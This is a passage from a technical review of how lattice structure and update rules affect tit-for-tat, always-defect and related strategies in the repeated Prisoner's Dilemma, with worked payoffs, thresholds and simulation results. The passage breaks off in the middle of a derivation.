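# Direct reciprocity on lattices: how local interaction affects tit-for-tat and its rivals when no new strategies can appear

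## The repeated game, the lattice and the rule of no mutation

Direct reciprocity means helping or refusing to help a partner according to how that partner behaved in earlier rounds. It is one of the standard explanations for cooperation between individuals who are not relatives. For example, vampire bats share food with bats that share food in turn. Evolutionary game theorists study direct reciprocity with models in which players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma and strategies multiply or die out according to their scores. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat.

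The simplest models of direct reciprocity assume that any player can meet any other. In lattice models, each player occupies a site on a regular grid, interacts only with its immediate neighbours, and can be replaced by a copy of a neighbour. In many of these models, copying is the only source of strategies, so no strategy can appear that was not on the grid at the start.

### One round and many rounds

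In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Because T > R > P > S, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, but each player gets less when both defect than when both cooperate. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The customary values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997) used them in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, one of the early studies of tit-for-tat on a lattice.

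A simpler version, the donation game, has only two parameters. A cooperator gives up c so that the partner gains a larger amount b, and a defector does nothing. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and defecting always earns c more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. With the customary values, defecting earns 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator but only 1 more against a defector, so that game cannot be written exactly as a donation game.

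After each round, the same two players meet again with probability w, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), which is 5 when w = 0.8 and 100 when w = 0.99. Neither player knows which round will be the last, so a player who defects now may face retaliation later.

Four strategies for this repeated game matter most:

- Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
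- Always defect (ALLD) and always cooperate (ALLC) pay no attention to the partner.
- Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S).

After the first round, each of them needs to remember only one round:

| Last round (own move, partner's move) | TFT | WSLS | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
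| Cooperate, defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defect, cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Defect, defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

TFT and WSLS differ only after a round in which the player itself defected. WSLS then defects again if the partner cooperated and cooperates if both defected, while TFT does the opposite. Against ALLD, a WSLS player who opens with cooperation therefore cooperates in every other round for as long as the game lasts, and the defector collects T each time. Against a TFT player who opens with cooperation, the defector collects T only in the first round.

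### When anyone can meet anyone

The comparison case is a very large, well-mixed population, in which every player is equally likely to meet any other. Suppose it contains only TFT and ALLD.

Two TFT players cooperate throughout, so each collects R for an expected 1/(1 − w) rounds. A TFT player who meets a defector gets S in the first round and defects from then on. The second round happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so on, so the later rounds are worth P(w + w² + w³ + …) = wP/(1 − w). The defector gets T in the first round and the same amount afterwards. With the usual payoffs and w = 0.8, the totals are as follows.

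| Payoff to | Partner plays TFT | Partner plays ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | R/(1 − w) = 15 | S + wP/(1 − w) = 4 |
| ALLD | T + wP/(1 − w) = 9 | P/(1 − w) = 5 |

A strategy is evolutionarily stable against a rival if rare copies of that rival cannot displace it once it is common. When nearly everyone plays TFT, nearly all games are against TFT, so only the first column matters. TFT is stable if R/(1 − w) is greater than T + wP/(1 − w), which rearranges to w > (T − R)/(T − P). For the customary payoffs the threshold is 0.5, or two rounds on average. In the donation game it becomes w > c/b, the form that Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) start from in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*. They note that the same payoffs describe Grim, a harsher strategy that never cooperates again after one defection. Grim and TFT make the same moves against an unconditional defector.

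This is stability against ALLD only. A rival that alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with a defection, collects T and S by turns against TFT, and TFT can keep it out only if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), or two thirds. Selection cannot remove ALLC, because it cooperates with TFT in every round and earns exactly what TFT earns. Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that no deterministic strategy is evolutionarily stable against all others in the repeated game. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) cites this result as a reason for caution about what "success" means for TFT. The outcome therefore depends on which strategies are present at the start.

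It is much harder for TFT to become established than to stay established. A rare TFT player meets almost only defectors. Against them it gets S in the first round, where a defector would get P, and P in every later round. It therefore finishes P − S, or one point, behind however long the game lasts, so ALLD is evolutionarily stable against TFT for every w below 1.

Between these extremes lies a break-even point. At w = 0.8, TFT does 6 points better than ALLD when the partner plays TFT (15 against 9) and 1 point worse when the partner plays ALLD (4 against 5). The two effects balance when there is one TFT player for every six defectors, a share of one seventh, or about 14%. For any w above 0.5, the share that TFT must exceed in order to grow is

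(1 − w)/(3w − 1).

This threshold is 50% at w = 0.6, about 6% at w = 0.9, and about 0.5% at w = 0.99. For the donation game, it is c(1 − w)/(w(b − c)). Long games make the threshold very small but never remove it, and nothing in the model explains how the first few percent of TFT players arose.

In a finite population, chance can sometimes carry TFT over the barrier. Ohtsuki and Nowak use a rule of thumb for large populations in which payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. A single newcomer has a better-than-neutral chance of fixation, the takeover of the whole population, if its strategy would earn more than its rival when a third of the population used it. With the customary payoffs, TFT meets this condition against ALLD when w is above two thirds, but the advantage can be small. In a worked case from *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016), one TFT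 player among 99 defectors has a fixation probability of 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer, whose strategy makes no difference to its payoff.

### Putting the players on a lattice

The simplest lattice is a line of sites with its ends joined to make a ring, so that each player has two neighbours. On a square grid there are two common choices. The von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four sites to the north, east, south and west. The Moore neighbourhood consists of the eight sites a chess king could reach in one move (Hauert 2003, *2×2 games*). Modellers usually join the opposite edges of the grid as well, because players at a border would otherwise have fewer neighbours. The number of neighbours, k, is 2, 4 or 8 in these cases.

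Each player plays a separate repeated game with each neighbour, so a TFT player between a cooperator and a defector keeps cooperating with the first and stops cooperating with the second. Its score is the sum over all its games. If n of its k neighbours play TFT and the rest play ALLD, it scores n times TFT's payoff against TFT plus (k − n) times TFT's payoff against ALLD. On a ring with w = 0.8, a TFT player with one neighbour of each kind scores 15 + 4 = 19, and an ALLD player in the same position scores 9 + 5 = 14. These scores depend on the strategies of the player's neighbours, not on the share of TFT in the whole population, and copying among neighbours soon makes the local mix very different from the average.

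After the games are played, the update rule determines which player is replaced, when, and by a copy of whom. In a 1984 model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, each player switched to the strategy of its most successful neighbour. Nakamaru and colleagues instead made low scorers die sooner and immediately filled each empty site with a copy of a randomly chosen neighbour. They point out that "death" can equally stand for a person who abandons their own behaviour and adopts a neighbour's, which is probably the better reading for human societies. The choice of rule can change the outcome considerably, even with the same game and grid.

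### What space does without memory

On a lattice of TFT players, both memory and location support cooperation. To see what location does alone, Martin Nowak and Robert May removed memory. In their 1992 model, every player is either ALLC or ALLD and each game lasts a single round, so w = 0. In a well-mixed population, the cooperators would disappear. Nowak and May fixed R at 1 and both P and S at 0, so only T varies. Because P equals S, the game is a borderline Prisoner's Dilemma, but *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) reports that making S slightly negative leaves the qualitative results unchanged. Each player adds up its payoffs from all its neighbours. Then all players update simultaneously, each copying the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself.

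Simple arithmetic shows how cooperators can survive. On a grid where each player has eight neighbours, a single defector among cooperators earns 8T, more than anyone nearby, so all eight neighbours copy it in the next step. This creates a 3 × 3 block of defectors who mostly face one another. A defector at a corner of the block earns 5T and touches a cooperator who earns 7. If T is below 7/5, the corner turns back to cooperation, and the block soon shrinks to a single defector. The cycle then starts again, so defection keeps recurring but never spreads far.

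Similar reasoning applies to a straight front between cooperators and defectors. A cooperator on the front has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has three and earns 3T. Below T = 5/3, the cooperators advance. Between 5/3 and 8/3, the front stays still because the cooperators on it can copy those in the row behind, who earn 8. Above 8/3, the defectors advance.

The outcome for the whole grid is less simple because real patterns have corners and gaps as well as straight edges. Szabó and Fáth describe a narrow range, from T = 8/5 to 5/3, in which cooperators and defectors keep invading each other and their proportions settle at about the same level from almost any starting pattern. Outside this range, the outcome depends on the starting pattern. A solid block of cooperators at least three sites wide and three long can survive up to T = 8/3, but a random pattern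 with few cooperators is unlikely to contain such a block.

Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, later confirmed Nowak and May's critical values analytically and worked through the grid with four neighbours. The early stages of a run can be misleading. In one run on a 40 × 40 grid, with T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 0.5 and S = 0, half the players began as cooperators. Within a few generations only small islands of cooperators remained, but these then grew until cooperators were the majority.

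Doebeli and Hauert treat the promotion of cooperation by spatial structure in the Prisoner's Dilemma as an unambiguous finding. The direction of the effect may be clear, but its size depends heavily on the details. In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) simulated the donation game on a grid with four neighbours, where players revised their strategies one at a time and occasionally copied a neighbour who was doing worse. Cooperators died out once c exceeded about 2.1% of the net benefit b − c, so b had to be roughly 48 times c for unconditional cooperators to survive. In a well-mixed population with w = 0.8, TFT can resist defectors when b is only 1.25 times c. The two thresholds measure different things, since the first is for cooperators surviving from a random start and the second is for TFT that is already established. Still, the gap is so wide that attributing most of the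 cooperation to the lattice would be a mistake in a model that also has long repeated games.

### No mutation, and no slips

All these lattice models leave out mutation, a change of strategy that does not copy a neighbour and so can introduce or restore an absent strategy. Without it, a player can only adopt a strategy that a neighbour already has. Szabó and Fáth call imitation "non-innovative" because it can spread or eliminate a strategy but cannot bring one back. Once a single strategy fills the lattice, players have nothing else to copy and the process stops for good. This is called an absorbing state, and Hauert and Szabó observe that spatial games without mutation always have such states. Nakamaru and colleagues ran each simulation on a ring of 500 sites until it reached one, with either TFT or ALLD on every site. The word "mutant" can be confusing because theorists also use it for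 a rare rival that they add to the population at the start. Axelrod's 1984 simulation, for example, began with a lattice full of TFT in which one player had "mutated" to ALLD, and after that players changed strategy only by copying.

An execution error differs from a mutation because the player gets a single move wrong but keeps the same strategy. Ohtsuki and Nowak, for example, analyse TFT players who make the wrong move with a fixed probability in each round and remain TFT players throughout. A model can include errors without mutation, or mutation without errors. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* (2022), some simulations include errors but no mutation, and others add a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000 per player per time step. Mutation in that model changes how error-prone a player is.

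Mistakes are especially damaging to TFT. If one of two TFT players defects by mistake, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating defections until another mistake interrupts the pattern. In a long enough game, two TFT players cooperate in only half of their rounds, even when mistakes are very rare, according to calculations in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022). Two WSLS players recover almost at once. The player who defected by mistake has earned T and defects again, while the partner has earned S and switches to defection. Both then receive P, both switch, and cooperation resumes. Two TFT players therefore earn the 15 points from each other at w = 0.8 only if neither ever makes a mistake.

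## How clusters of tit-for-tat players grow or shrink among defectors

A few TFT players among defectors can sometimes take over a lattice, whereas in a large well-mixed population they always lose ground, however long the games last. Nakamaru and colleagues worked out when TFT takes over in a lattice model where every site holds either TFT or ALLD and no other strategy can appear.

A player with total score B dies at the rate exp(−aB), and a copy of a random neighbour replaces it, whatever that neighbour's score. The constant a controls how strongly a player's score affects its death rate. Scores become very large as w approaches 1, so the model uses a = 0.2(1 − w) to keep death rates comparable. Deaths happen one at a time, whereas in Nowak and May's model all players update together.

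### Only the edges move

On a ring, a random starting arrangement quickly turns into long runs of TFT and long runs of ALLD. When a player with two neighbours of the other kind dies, that other kind always takes its place, so isolated players soon disappear. A player inside a run has two neighbours like itself, so another player of the same kind replaces it when it dies.

Most of the scores on the ring therefore have no effect on the outcome. At w = 0.8, a TFT player inside a run scores 30 and a defector inside a run scores 10. The defector's death rate is more than twice as high (0.67 against 0.30), but another defector always replaces it. High scores in the middle of a TFT cluster don't help TFT spread either. Clusters grow or shrink only at their edges, where a TFT player and a defector are neighbours.

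Each of these two players has one neighbour of each kind, so their scores are:

- TFT at the edge: R/(1 − w) + S + wP/(1 − w)
- ALLD at the edge: T + wP/(1 − w) + P/(1 − w)

If either of them dies, there is an even chance that the site changes hands, because one of its two neighbours plays TFT and the other plays ALLD. The edge therefore tends to move towards the player who dies sooner, and TFT gains ground if its edge score is higher. The term wP/(1 − w) appears in both scores and cancels. What remains is (R − P)/(1 − w) > T − S, which rearranges to

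w > (T − S − R + P)/(T − S).

For the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.6 (2.5 rounds on average), compared with 0.5 in a well-mixed population. In the donation game, the edge condition is w > 2c/(b + c), which is also always stricter than the well-mixed condition w > c/b.

The threshold of 0.6 is also the value of w at which TFT and ALLD do equally well in a well-mixed population split evenly between them. A player at an edge on the ring always has one neighbour of each type, so it faces the same even split whatever the composition of the whole population.

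The simulations match this calculation. Nakamaru and colleagues started rings of 500 sites with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% TFT players and ran each combination of w and starting share 100 times. Whatever the starting share, ALLD took over when w was below 0.6 and TFT took over when it was above 0.6.

### The chances of a single tit-for-tat player

Comparing scores at the edge shows whether a cluster tends to grow or shrink, but a small cluster can still die out by chance. At w = 0.8, the edge scores are 19 for TFT and 14 for ALLD. With a = 0.04, the death rates are exp(−0.76) = 0.468 for the TFT player and exp(−0.56) = 0.571 for the defector. A cluster of two or more has two edges, and half of the deaths at each edge change the site's strategy, so the cluster gains members at a rate of 0.571 and loses them at a rate of 0.468. About 55% of the changes are gains, so the cluster's size follows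 a random walk with a slight upward tendency.

A single TFT player is in a worse position. Both of its neighbours defect, so it scores only 8 and dies at a rate of 0.726, and its death ends the cluster. The first change is a gain only 44% of the time. Even then, the new pair has an 82% chance (0.468/0.571) of shrinking back to one player at some point. If s is the single player's chance of founding a cluster that never dies out, then

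s = 0.440 × (0.181 + 0.819s),

which gives s ≈ 0.125. The general formula that Nakamaru and colleagues derive for an endless line gives the same value, and their simulations on 500 sites fit the formula well.

So about seven out of eight lone TFT players disappear even when conditions favour them. By the same calculation, larger clusters are much safer, with a chance of lasting survival of about 28% for a pair, 61% for a cluster of five and 86% for a cluster of ten. Longer games raise a lone player's chance only to about 25% as w approaches 1, because its first two neighbours are defectors in any case.

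These probabilities depend on how strongly scores affect death rates. Halving a at w = 0.8 would reduce the lone player's chance to about 8% without moving the threshold of 0.6. Still, one in eight is high for a ring of 500 sites, where a neutral newcomer would take over only once in 500 attempts. The model has no mutation to keep supplying lone TFT players until one succeeds, but a ring that starts with 10% TFT players has about 50 of them, so at least one cluster will very likely last.

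### Calculating with pairs of neighbours

The edge calculation is easy on a line because every edge looks the same. On a grid, clusters have irregular outlines, and players at the edge have different numbers of TFT neighbours. Nakamaru and colleagues therefore tested two approximate methods on the line before applying them to a grid.

The cruder method, the mean-field approximation, uses only the overall share of TFT players and assumes that each neighbour is TFT with that probability. Pair approximation also uses the probability that a neighbour of a TFT player is TFT. If half the players are TFT and they are arranged at random, both numbers are 0.5. As clusters form, the second number rises even if the overall share stays the same.

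Suppose that half the players on a ring are TFT, and that 90% of the neighbours of TFT players are also TFT. How the population changes depends partly on how often a TFT player sits between two defectors. The mean-field estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5% of sites. Pair approximation gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%, because each neighbour of a TFT player has only a 10% chance of being a defector. This is still approximate because it assumes that, once the middle player's strategy is known, the left neighbour's strategy gives no further information about the right neighbour's.

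Multiplying the frequencies of such triplets by the death rates gives one equation for the overall share of TFT and another for the probability that a TFT player's neighbour also plays TFT. On the line, this probability rises towards 1. Once clusters are long, nearly all changes happen at their edges, and the equation for the overall share reduces to the comparison between the two players at an edge. Pair approximation therefore gives the correct threshold of 0.6.

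The mean-field approximation does badly. It predicts that TFT can resist rare defectors only if

w > (2T − S − R)/(2T − S − P),

which is 7/9, or about 0.778. It also predicts that rare TFT players can never invade. At w = 0.8, TFT would need to start with about 89% of the population, whereas in the simulations it won from 10%.

At w = 0.7, a lone defector between two TFT players scores 14.7, while each of its neighbours scores 12.3, so the defector is likely to outlive them and gain a site. But two adjacent defectors score only 10.7 each, while the TFT players beside them still score 12.3, so the defectors tend to lose sites. The mean-field approximation does not capture this reversal because it treats the second defector as if it were at a random place on the ring, probably among TFT players.

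### Harming a neighbour and taking its site

The size of the mean-field error is surprising at first, because the well-mixed model also ignores clustering but has a threshold of 0.5 for a stable TFT population, rather than the mean-field value of 0.778. Nakamaru and colleagues explain the difference by imagining two populations whose players change places at random.

In the first population, the players change places after a death but before anyone fills the empty site. The dead player's old neighbours are therefore no more likely than other players to fill it, and the outcome matches that of the well-mixed model. In the second population, a copy of an old neighbour fills the site before the players change places. This order of events corresponds to the mean-field approximation. A player in the second population can gain by lowering a neighbour's score, because the neighbour then dies sooner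 and leaves a site that the player's strategy may fill. Nakamaru and colleagues call this the advantage of being spiteful.

ALLD benefits from this effect. At w = 0.55, a lone defector on a ring of TFT players scores 12.4, less than the 13.3 of a TFT player with two TFT neighbours, so it would lose in a well-mixed population. But it lowers its two neighbours' scores to 7.9 each, and their sites are the ones it can take. If it gains one, the two defectors score 8.4 each, still more than the 7.9 of the TFT players beside them. By the formula for an endless line, a single defector has about a 7% chance of founding a cluster that spreads without limit at w = 0.55, and no chance at w = 0.6 or above.

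Some strains of *E. coli* offer a biological parallel. They make a toxin, colicin, to which they are immune. They grow more slowly than strains that don't make the toxin, but they gain space by killing their neighbours.

Likeness between neighbours counteracts the gain from harming them. As clusters form, TFT players meet each other more often than expected from their overall share, and defectors increasingly meet other defectors. On the ring, the gain from harming neighbours raises the threshold for TFT's stability from 0.5 to 0.778, and likeness lowers it to 0.6.

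Because likeness recovers only part of the loss, TFT can do worse on a ring than in a well-mixed population when it is common, although local interaction helps it when it is rare. At w = 0.55, TFT would win in a well-mixed population if it started with more than about 69% of the players, but on the ring ALLD wins even when 90% of the players start as TFT. At w = 0.65, TFT would need to start with about 37% of the players to win in a well-mixed population, but on the ring it wins from 10%.

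### A grid with eight neighbours

The advantage of harming a neighbour should shrink as the number of neighbours grows, because a defector then spoils a smaller part of each victim's score. The mean-field calculation shows this most directly. For k neighbours, its threshold for a stable TFT population is

w = (kT − S − (k − 1)R)/(kT − S − (k − 1)P).

With the usual payoffs, this is 0.778 for two neighbours, 0.647 for four and 0.576 for eight, and it approaches the well-mixed value of 0.5 as k grows.

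Nakamaru and colleagues found that a square grid with eight neighbours per player gives a result between those for the ring and the well-mixed population. According to pair approximation, TFT can resist rare defectors above about w = 0.49, and ALLD can resist rare TFT players below about w = 0.77. Between these values, whichever strategy starts with a large enough share takes over.

| Model | TFT resists rare ALLD if w is above | Rare TFT can displace ALLD if w is above |
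|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.5 | Never |
| Ring, mean-field | 0.778 | Never |
| Ring, pair approximation | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Eight-neighbour grid, mean-field | 0.576 | Never |
| Eight-neighbour grid, pair approximation | 0.49 | 0.77 |

On this grid, the help from likeness slightly outweighs the harm from spite where TFT is already common, since 0.49 is just below the well-mixed value. Rare TFT players again benefit most, and they can displace ALLD here if the games are long enough.

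The simulations broadly support pair approximation. On a 20 × 20 grid, TFT became stable somewhere between w = 0.5 and 0.6, and ALLD lost stability between 0.6 and 0.8. In one run at w = 0.8 that began with equal numbers of TFT and ALLD players, patches had formed by time 100, and TFT filled the grid by time 700. For several combinations of w and starting share, however, some runs ended with TFT and others with ALLD. With only 400 players on the grid, chance could decide the result.

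On a 100 × 100 grid, repeated runs from the same starting share always had the same winner. At w = 0.6, TFT took over in all 50 runs when it started with 70% or 90% of the sites, but ALLD won when TFT started with 50% or less. In a well-mixed population, the break-even share at this value of w is also 50%, so the grid gave TFT no visible advantage. But in longer games, above about w = 0.7, rare TFT players could invade.

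### Why the size of the lattice matters

In both pair approximation and the simulations, the outcome on the eight-neighbour grid depends on the starting mix. Nakamaru and colleagues point out that this dependence should disappear on an infinitely large grid. Any random arrangement on an infinite grid contains, somewhere, a large area dominated by TFT and another dominated by ALLD, however unequal the overall shares. These areas eventually meet, and the strategy that advances at the boundary wins. The starting share affects only how far apart the areas are. Pair approximation misses this effect because it does not represent large regions that differ from one another.

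Scores at a straight boundary on the eight-neighbour grid suggest how large the gap between finite and infinite lattices might be. A TFT player on the boundary has five TFT neighbours and three defectors, and the defector opposite has the reverse. At w = 0.6, their scores are 42 and 32, so the defector dies more than twice as fast. TFT has the higher score at a straight boundary whenever w is above one third. Real boundaries soon become ragged, so one third is probably not the threshold for an infinite grid. But the scores suggest that a large block of TFT could grow at w = 0.6, even though ALLD won on the 100 × 100 grid from an even start. A random arrangement of 10,000 players is very unlikely to contain such a block.

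Mathematicians have since proved versions of the infinite-lattice argument for related models. Cox and Durrett (2015), in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, analysed grids in three or more dimensions with opposite sides joined, where payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction. When each of two strategies can resist the other when common, one strategy wins from any random starting mix on a large enough grid. The winner is the one whose break-even share is below one half, after an adjustment for how neighbours come to resemble each other. The same half-and-half comparison applies at an edge on the ring.

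"Large enough" depends on how strong selection is. On a grid with L sites along each side, a strategy takes time proportional to L² to spread across the whole grid by copying. If selection acts much faster than that, different strategies can prevail in different regions, and the boundaries between them determine the outcome, as on an infinite lattice. If selection is much slower, copying mixes the entire grid before payoffs make a noticeable difference, and the starting share determines the outcome, as in a mixed population. For a cubic grid with 100 sites along each side, the changeover comes when payoffs alter reproduction by roughly one part in 10,000. With even weaker selection, around one part in a million, chance overwhelms the effect of payoffs. The theorem does not cover the square grid of Nakamaru and colleagues, which has two dimensions and much stronger selection.

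*Evolutionary games on the lattice* (Lanchier, 2013) models an infinite lattice without assuming weak selection. Players with positive payoffs spread their strategy to neighbours at a rate equal to the payoff. For a line of players with two neighbours each and the customary payoffs for TFT and ALLD, Lanchier proved that ALLD wins for every w below 0.6 and TFT wins for every w above 7/9, from any random start that includes both. The theorem does not settle which strategy wins between 0.6 and 7/9, but Lanchier's simulations and an argument about boundaries suggest that TFT does. Another theorem, for lattices of any dimension, shows that a strategy can win from an arbitrarily low starting density if it earns enough against itself while the other payoffs stay fixed.

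Simulations on small grids are still relevant despite these results, because real groups are finite. Nakamaru and colleagues suggest that a lattice of reasonable but limited size may be the better model for many biological and social situations. In such a group, the starting mix can matter a great deal. But the break-even share from a 20 × 20 or 100 × 100 grid is not a fixed property of the game.

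### When the players move around

All the players so far stay at their sites. Another group of models lets players move at random along a line and tracks the density of each strategy at each point. In these models, a cluster of TFT players spreads as a travelling wave, a front that keeps its shape as it moves into the defectors' region.

Hutson and Vickers (1992), in *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's*, studied such fronts for any two strategies that are each stable when common. A strategy's margin in their model is what it earns against itself minus what its rival earns against it. If both strategies move at the same rate, the one with the larger margin advances. For TFT and ALLD with the customary payoffs and a fixed w, TFT has the larger margin when w is above 0.6, the same condition as on the ring. A strategy that moves faster than its rival needs a larger margin to win, and numerical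 calculations suggest it needs about 1.5 times the margin if it moves twice as fast. Their proof that these fronts exist requires a technical restriction on the parameters, but their numerical work indicates that the fronts also occur without it.

In a population of moving players, however, w should not be fixed in advance, because movement affects whether two players meet again. Ferrière and Michod (1996), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations*, built this into their model. They divided the line into small cells with two players in each. The same two players meet again only if both survive and end up in the same cell for the next round, so w depends on movement, lifespan and the time between rounds. For the donation game, TFT advances into a population of defectors if

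w/(1 + (1 − w)f) > c/b,

where f is approximately the ratio of TFT's movement rate to ALLD's, raised to the power 0.61. When the two rates are equal, f is 1 and the condition becomes w > 2c/(b + c), exactly as at an edge on the ring.

Ferrière and Michod found that TFT could invade only if the defectors moved at more than a minimum rate, even though movement can let defectors exploit one partner and escape to the next. TFT did best when it moved about as fast as the defectors or somewhat faster. In their explanation, a TFT player who moves out among defectors is safer if it lands beside another TFT player from the same cluster, or beside a defector it already knows and will not cooperate with. In a separate calculation for a cluster 20 cells wide, the chance that a TFT player left the cluster and met another member outside it peaked at about 20%, when players had a 92% chance of changing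 cells between rounds. Mobility above that level was less useful because the players scattered too widely.

Whether defectors' movement helps TFT invade depends on the model's assumptions, particularly about memory. In Ferrière and Michod's model, players can recognise each other wherever they meet, but they remember only the last round. In *The spatial struggle of tit-for-tat and defect* (Hutson and Vickers, 1995), players remember all their opponents until one of the two leaves the place where they met, and local population density can vary. *Wave Patterns in Spatial Games and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Ferrière and Michod, 1999) compares numerical examples from the two models. In both, TFT could invade when its own movement rate was neither very low nor very high, but defectors had to move faster than a minimum rate in one model and slower than a maximum rate in the other.

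The models also differ on whether the two strategies can coexist. In Ferrière and Michod's model, one strategy completely replaces the other, and Nakamaru and colleagues never saw TFT and ALLD coexist permanently on their lattices. Hutson and Vickers's 1995 model allows stable coexistence, either at constant densities or in a fixed spatial pattern.

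## The rule for replacing players

In the model of Nakamaru and colleagues, a low score shortens a player's life, and a copy of a random neighbour fills the empty site. Under another rule, players die at random, and higher-scoring neighbours are more likely to fill the site with a copy of themselves. Switching from the first rule to the second can reverse the outcome on a ring, even if the game, the players and their starting positions stay the same.

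### Four common rules

Theorists mostly use four update rules, each of which changes one site at a time. A player's fitness is a fixed baseline plus some multiple of their score.

- Birth-death: All players compete to reproduce, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. A copy of the winner replaces one of the winner's neighbours at random.
- Pairwise comparison: A random player compares scores with one random neighbour. The further the neighbour is ahead, the more likely the player is to adopt its strategy.
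- Death-birth: A random player dies. Its neighbours compete for the empty site, each with a chance proportional to its fitness.
- Imitation: A random player either keeps its strategy or adopts a neighbour's. This works like death-birth, except that the player itself is one of the candidates.

McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, call birth-death and death-birth "genetic" rules because a new individual takes over the site. Under the two "cultural" rules, imitation and pairwise comparison, the same individual changes strategy. This distinction is loose, because a "death" can also stand for a change of habit, as in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023). On that reading, the rules differ in how much people know, since they can see how well all their neighbours are doing under death-birth and imitation, but only how well one is doing under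 pairwise comparison.

### Who competes with whom

In this example, a run of cooperators borders a run of defectors on a ring, and each game lasts one round. TFT has no chance to retaliate, so it is the same as ALLC. With the usual payoffs, the cooperator at the boundary scores R + S = 3 and the defector next to it scores T + P = 6. For simplicity, fitness equals the score.

Under birth-death updating, the edge moves only when one of these two players reproduces and its copy replaces the other. The defector is twice as likely to do this, so the defectors advance. Pairwise comparison compares the same two players, and the defectors advance under that rule too.

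Under death-birth updating, the two players at the edge are equally likely to die. If the cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it and the defector at the edge compete for its site. Both score 6, so each is equally likely to take it. If the defector dies, the cooperator at the edge, which scores 3, competes with the defector further in, which scores 2, and the cooperator takes the site 60% of the time. On average, then, the cooperators advance, although they have no memory and lose heavily to the defectors they play against.

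Imitation again favors defectors because a player's own score also counts. When they update, the cooperator at the edge switches to defection with probability 6/15, or 40%, and the defector switches to cooperation with probability 3/11, or 27%.

In a birth-death contest, a defector competes with the player it has just exploited, so it benefits from spite, because lowering that player's payoff weakens a rival. Under death-birth updating, the two candidates for a site on the ring are two steps apart and have not played each other. Exploiting a neighbour still earns the defector T, but it no longer weakens the defector's rival for the site. Ohtsuki and Nowak give much the same explanation for the difference.

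When payoffs affect reproduction rather than death, how well cooperation does still depends on the updating rule. In *Score-dependent fertility model for the evolution of cooperation in a lattice* (1998), Nakamaru, Nogami and Iwasa studied a model in which a high score helps a player fill a vacant site instead of helping it survive. Ohtsuki and Nowak identify this model with death-birth updating and report that it was more favourable to cooperation than the 1997 model. Payoffs also affect reproduction under birth-death updating, but that rule is unfavourable to cooperators.

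*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) resolves the puzzle by letting payoffs act on either birth or death, with either one coming first. It assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs affect fitness only slightly, and covers a class of networks that includes regular lattices. If payoffs act on the second step, when only the neighbours of one site compete, selection favours a strategy under the same condition as in death-birth updating, even if that step is a death. If payoffs act on the first step, when the whole population competes, the condition is the same as in a well-mixed population, whether that step is a birth or a death. The 1997 model therefore belongs with birth-death updating, although its scores act on death.

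### A correction to the payoffs

Ohtsuki and Nowak worked out how these rules affect direct reciprocity when every player has the same number of neighbours, k, for any k of three or more. They assume a very large population and weak selection. Each player is either a defector or a reciprocator who uses TFT or Grim.

Under these assumptions, the average change in each strategy's share is the same as in a well-mixed population with slightly different payoffs. Write a12 for the payoff of strategy 1 against strategy 2, and so on. The payoffs to use are then:

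| Payoff to | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | a11 | a12 + H |
| Strategy 2 | a21 − H | a22 |

The correction H depends on the update rule:

- Birth-death and pairwise comparison: H = (a11 + a12 − a21 − a22)/(k − 2)
- Death-birth: H = ((k + 1)a11 + a12 − a21 − (k + 1)a22)/((k + 1)(k − 2))
- Imitation: H = ((k + 3)a11 + 3a12 − 3a21 − (k + 3)a22)/((k + 3)(k − 2))

Under birth-death updating, H is positive if strategy 1 would do better than strategy 2 in an even mix of the two, so the network favours whichever strategy has this advantage. Death-birth updating gives k + 1 times as much weight to what each strategy earns against itself as to what it earns against the other. This favours TFT because two TFT players earn more than two defectors do. All three corrections shrink towards zero as k grows, and the dynamics approach those of a well-mixed population.

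In the repeated donation game, with TFT as strategy 1 and ALLD as strategy 2, the payoffs are a11 = (b − c)/(1 − w), a12 = −c, a21 = b and a22 = 0. Suppose each player has four neighbours and w = 0.5. Games then last two rounds on average, so two TFT players earn 2(b − c) each.

With birth-death updating, H comes to (b − 3c)/2. TFT is stable if its payoff against itself beats the defector's corrected payoff against TFT:

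2(b − c) > b − (b − 3c)/2,

which means b/c > 7/3, or 2.33. Rare TFT players can spread if their corrected payoff against defectors is above zero, the payoff of two defectors:

−c + (b − 3c)/2 > 0,

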